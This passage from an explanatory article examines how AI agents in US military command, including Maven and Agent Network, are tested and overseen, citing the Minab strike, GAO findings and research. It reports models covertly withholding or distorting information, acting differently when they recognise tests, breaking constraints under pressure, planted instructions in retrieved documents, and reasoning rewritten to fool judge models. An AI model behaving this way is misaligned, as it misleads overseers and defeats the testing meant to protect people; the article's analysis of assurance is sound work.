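- **Fewer people.** The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.
- **Reliance on AI.** Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

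Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The New Indian Express notes that nothing reported so far shows that AI chose the school as a target on its own.

The officials and Palantir could both be right, because Maven may have done everything its maker intended while staff relied on it for a check that nobody had assigned to it. A safety analysis should have identified who or what would catch an outdated record. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Palantir added tools after the strike that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible, but it doesn't settle who was responsible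 for the lack of one.

The error in the database was years old, and a slower headquarters might have made the same mistake, but speed affects how many such mistakes get through. Suppose one record in 200 is dangerously out of date. Staff who approve 20 targets a day will see one such record every ten days on average. Staff who approve 1,000 will see five a day and have much less time to notice each one. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

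### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on. If these assumptions fail for an agent, the argument connecting the evidence to the claims about it also fails, even if the claims are clear and there is plenty of good evidence. They illustrated this with hypothetical agents working in several headquarters.

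**Testers cannot try every case, so they group similar cases and test one from each group.** Suppose an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas, and also to move the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force attacks. A tester might group both as reassignments and try only the first. Better groups are hard to define because testers must consider the agent's whole sequence of steps, or trajectory. An agent that uses one of ten tools at each of eight steps has 100 million possible sequences. Some of them may produce an acceptable final answer through an unsafe action.

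Testers may not know what information an AI agent will receive, because the agent can choose its own sources. An agent that tracks shipping for a naval task group, for example, might choose which radars, aircraft and allied reports to consult. If testers add bad weather to an exercise, the agent may consult different sources, and the testers then can't tell whether the weather or the change of sources caused a worse result. An enemy could also plant instructions in a document that the agent retrieves. A language model receives both its orders and its data as text, so it may follow the planted instructions.

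Testers approve a system on the assumption that its connections will stay fixed, but in a coalition, one country may connect its own agent to a shared system after testing has ended. The new connection brings different rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chains of authority. The list of connected systems that the testers approved is then out of date, and it may no longer be clear which country is responsible for what.

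Repeated trials of a planning agent may not come from a stable process. Two staffs could give the same agent the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake. Small variations build up because each step depends on the one before. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step of taking the plan in a new direction, only about 61 per cent of 50-step runs will never do so (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

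Variation by itself is manageable, since testers can run more trials. It is harder to deal with trials that share a cause of failure, such as a mistaken note in the agent's memory. If n trials have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide roughly as much information as this number of independent trials:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of only 0.05, 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. If there were no failures, 300 independent trials would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, while 19 would show only that it is below about 15 per cent.

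**Test results can become invalid even if nobody changes the software.** For example, the shipping agent might store what it learns so that the next officer on watch has an up-to-date picture. If it stores its own guesses along with real observations and does not mark which is which, a guess that a fishing boat is hostile could affect its advice days later. The software would still have the same version number as on the day of the test, so nothing would prompt a new test. Developers could freeze or erase the memory, but the navy wanted the agent partly because it remembers.

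An AI agent that coordinates several levels of command may move one task ahead of another because new intelligence has arrived, as intended, or because it has misread the commander's intent and drifted from its objective. The two changes look identical from outside, and each produces new orders for the units below. Richard and colleagues found no accepted measure that separates sensible adaptation from drift. They also cite benchmarks in which many leading models broke their constraints under pressure to achieve a result.

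**Testing each agent separately gives only partial evidence that the whole system is safe.** Suppose a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the three plans assume different positions for the same troops. Testers could examine each agent for months without finding the fault, because it appears only when the plans are combined. In an experiment that the paper cites, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, though each model alone had complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a command system, but it shows that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system.

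**The system may be hard for a person to supervise.** An officer supervising an agent that continually reassigns units has to review proposals as fast as the agent produces them, and has the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. A very high approval rate may mean that the agent is reliable, or that the officer has stopped checking because of automation bias, which may also have affected the Patriot crews. Richard and colleagues recommend recording which proposals officers reject and why. A headquarters could also plant a few wrong proposals and count how many the officers catch, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into baggage X-rays.

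### Ten narrower claims

Developers could still make more limited claims about an agent. Richard and colleagues propose ten, and match each with methods that might support it:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Scenarios drawn from a declared operating domain, as for automated cars | An enemy makes military conditions hard to specify in advance |
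| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Review of each step | Costly to do at scale |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | A checking program between the agent and its tools | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule a program can enforce |
| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Many runs from the same starting point, then monitoring | A good average can hide local instability |
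| Testers can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays, and trials that alter one stored memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything based on the wrong information | Records of what the agent derived from what | Damage can build up before every copy changes |
| Confidence in the parts carries over to the assembled system | Tests and simulated attacks on the whole | Immature methods that cover only the chosen scenarios |
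| Testers can observe what agents pass to one another | Deliberately distorted messages, structured handovers | Protocols are still emerging |
| Testers can trace an error along the chain | Planted faults, and independent checks at each handover | Checks miss content that is well formed but wrong |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the assembly | Monitoring of the agents' joint behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

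The claim about checking actions is probably the easiest to support, because these checks work like runtime assurance for a fighter aircraft. A rule might require an officer's authorisation for every order that leaves the headquarters. The checking program would then block any unauthorised order before the model's text became an action. But this check can't determine whether the building at a set of coordinates is a barracks or a school. At Minab, people had the final authority, so a rule requiring their approval would not by itself have prevented the strike.

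Recognising a bad plan takes much more work because somebody has to read the steps, and developers increasingly give this job to a second language model. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judging model's false positive rate rose by as much as 90 per cent. They advise using such judges to sort cases for human attention, not to certify a system. A judge built on the same underlying model as the agent may also make the same mistakes, as separately written programs did in the experiments that Butler and Finelli discussed.

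One proposal for agents with a memory is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when the authority approved it. Operators give the copy a sample of the live agent's inputs and compare the two sets of answers. If the answers start to differ, the live agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. The comparison does not show which answer is better, because the live agent may have learned something useful. The researchers consider it an open question how large a difference should prompt a new test.

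Some of this evidence can come only from actual use, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding an agent as a decision that the authority has to keep making. Test results would expire under specified conditions, and a named owner would be responsible for what remains uncertain. The proposal is partly modeled on the FDA's advance plans for medical software, but those plans cover updates that a manufacturer chooses to make, while an agent's memory can change during every task.

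The researchers inferred the strain on the eight assumptions by comparing descriptions of agents with descriptions of test methods, most of which are older than the agents, and did not test any agents themselves. The inference seems safest for memory, since developers add memory so that past events will affect later behaviour. It is weaker for drifting objectives, because somebody would have to measure how often the drift happens in a headquarters. The paper covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

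The largest gap concerns supervision. Richard and colleagues identify it as one of the eight assumptions, but they do not assess how anyone could show that a person supervises an agent effectively, and none of the ten claims covers it. They explain that showing this would require experiments with people and a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour, because nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how reliable the agent is. Yet human judgement is the safeguard the Pentagon emphasises most in its announcement of Agent Network.

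### Models that recognise a test

All ten claims depend on an agent behaving in service as it did in its tests, but language models can sometimes tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on the discrimination scale that the Michigan team used for the sepsis alarm, and people scored 0.92. More capable models have since replaced the ones in that study.

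Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves, and in September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published evidence with OpenAI that it does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* is about covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such behaviour. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

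Some of this apparent thirtyfold improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests, and the researchers could not rule this out. After training, the models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this awareness, covert actions became rarer in models that thought they were being tested and more common in models that did not.

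An invented example shows what this would do to a certification test. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests. It misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of the tasks it takes for tests and in 5 per cent of the others. The testers will measure:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

If the model never thinks it is being tested while in service, it will misbehave 5 per cent of the time. Running 10,000 more trials would only give a more precise estimate of the 1.1 per cent rate measured in testing. This is a form of distribution shift in which the test is the unusual condition, and the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

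Military exercises may be particularly easy for an agent to recognise. They often involve fictitious countries and messages marked "exercise", and their data is tidier than in a war. Testers could use recordings of real operations instead, but these, like replayed traffic encounters, can't show how others would have reacted to a different decision. Monitoring the agent in service avoids both problems, but by then its advice already affects real decisions.

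The two studies used commercial models in artificial tasks, so they can't show how often an agent in a headquarters would behave differently in a test. But they weaken the usual inference that an agent with a clean test record will behave as well in use. Tests can also go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their tests of models' cyber capabilities. Richard and colleagues see these failures as signs that testing is still largely ad hoc, even at the companies that build the models.

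### Human judgement, testing and speed

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must also verify and validate these weapons and test them realistically. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

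The requirement to retest makes sense for a weapon that changes occasionally. An agent that stores something new after every task would, on a strict reading, need retesting after every task. Officials would have to decide which changes matter, and for that they would need the measure of drift that Richard and colleagues could not find.

The word "appropriate" sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of decisions per person. This flexibility is useful because a missile defence crew and a planning staff need different arrangements, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026) that appropriate human judgement requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, gained through development, testing and training.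 On that view, an officer who approves targets without knowing where the software is unreliable is not exercising appropriate judgement.

The directive's senior review also applies mainly to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The Pentagon says Agent Network does neither, so it probably doesn't need that review, even though the options it offers could affect far more strikes than a single autonomous weapon could.

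More detailed guidance, published in 2024 by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, divides testing into four parts: the model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people, and its performance in operations. The guidance covers the right subjects and recognises that an integrated system can behave in ways that testers can't trace to any component. But testing in stages, from the model to the complete system, works best when each stage can rely on the one before, which is one of the assumptions that agents weaken. Richard and colleagues also found that methods for monitoring changes in data are more mature than those for monitoring changes in an agent's behaviour.

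The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy emphasized speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. It also required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits the company tried to set on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of companies with models approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. A presidential memorandum of 5 June again called for rapid deployment and made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not assign the assurance work to an office or fund it.

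Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the official reason in a speech that January. He called military AI a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it). The argument has some force because a defence that arrives too late can cost lives, as in the saturation attacks that worry Hawley.

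But Hegseth's comparison depends on how large the impacts of imperfect alignment are, and testing is the main way to find that out for a particular model and task. The impacts can vary widely. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so the figures do not describe current models, but the range shows why a commander would want results for the model and task in question.

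Kane and Chaudhry also think that haste could be self-defeating. They welcome the removal of old barriers, but argue that when nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then work around it. The strategy's July deadline for first demonstrations of its main projects had already been missed.

Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. If a trial takes 15 minutes, ten copies of an agent can complete 3,000 trials in just over three days. If the trials are independent and none fails, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Finding out whether officers notice the agent's mistakes is much harder to do in a month, because it takes trained staff and realistic exercises. To show with the same confidence that 99 per cent of officers would respond correctly, testers would need 299 correct responses in a row.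 A short deadline is therefore likely to limit the evidence about human supervision first.

Companies would also keep releasing new models. If each of the eight approved companies released four a year, a new one would come out about every 11 days, and each would call into question the results for agents built on its predecessor.

Under the Pentagon's plans for robotic weapons, more of the evidence would come after the weapons are fielded. MeriTalk reports that in a letter of 19 October 2026, officials said the Pentagon would choose which autonomous systems to buy in quantity based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. Combat is the most realistic test and can reveal faults that no exercise would, but a system that fails in combat may already have killed someone.

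### Ten projects under review

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials about ten projects, out of more than 300, that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

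| Answer | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI principles | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The six teams that identified risks had not necessarily done anything wrong, since any safety programme starts by finding hazards. It would be more worrying if the other four had never looked. The three answers about monitoring are harder to defend. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why their officials did not know. But monitoring an agent requires records of what it did and where it got its information, and engineers have to build in that record-keeping from the start.

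GAO's ten projects are too few to describe all 300, and GAO selected them rather than drawing them at random. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO also found that most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the principles, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The principles come from a memo, and the GAO official who directed the review said they don't have the force of a department instruction.

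The office that is supposed to help these teams is very small. In February 2026 its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that closer cooperation could have eased problems they had during that time. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, Military Times reports. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. As of 22 October it had done neither, and officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.
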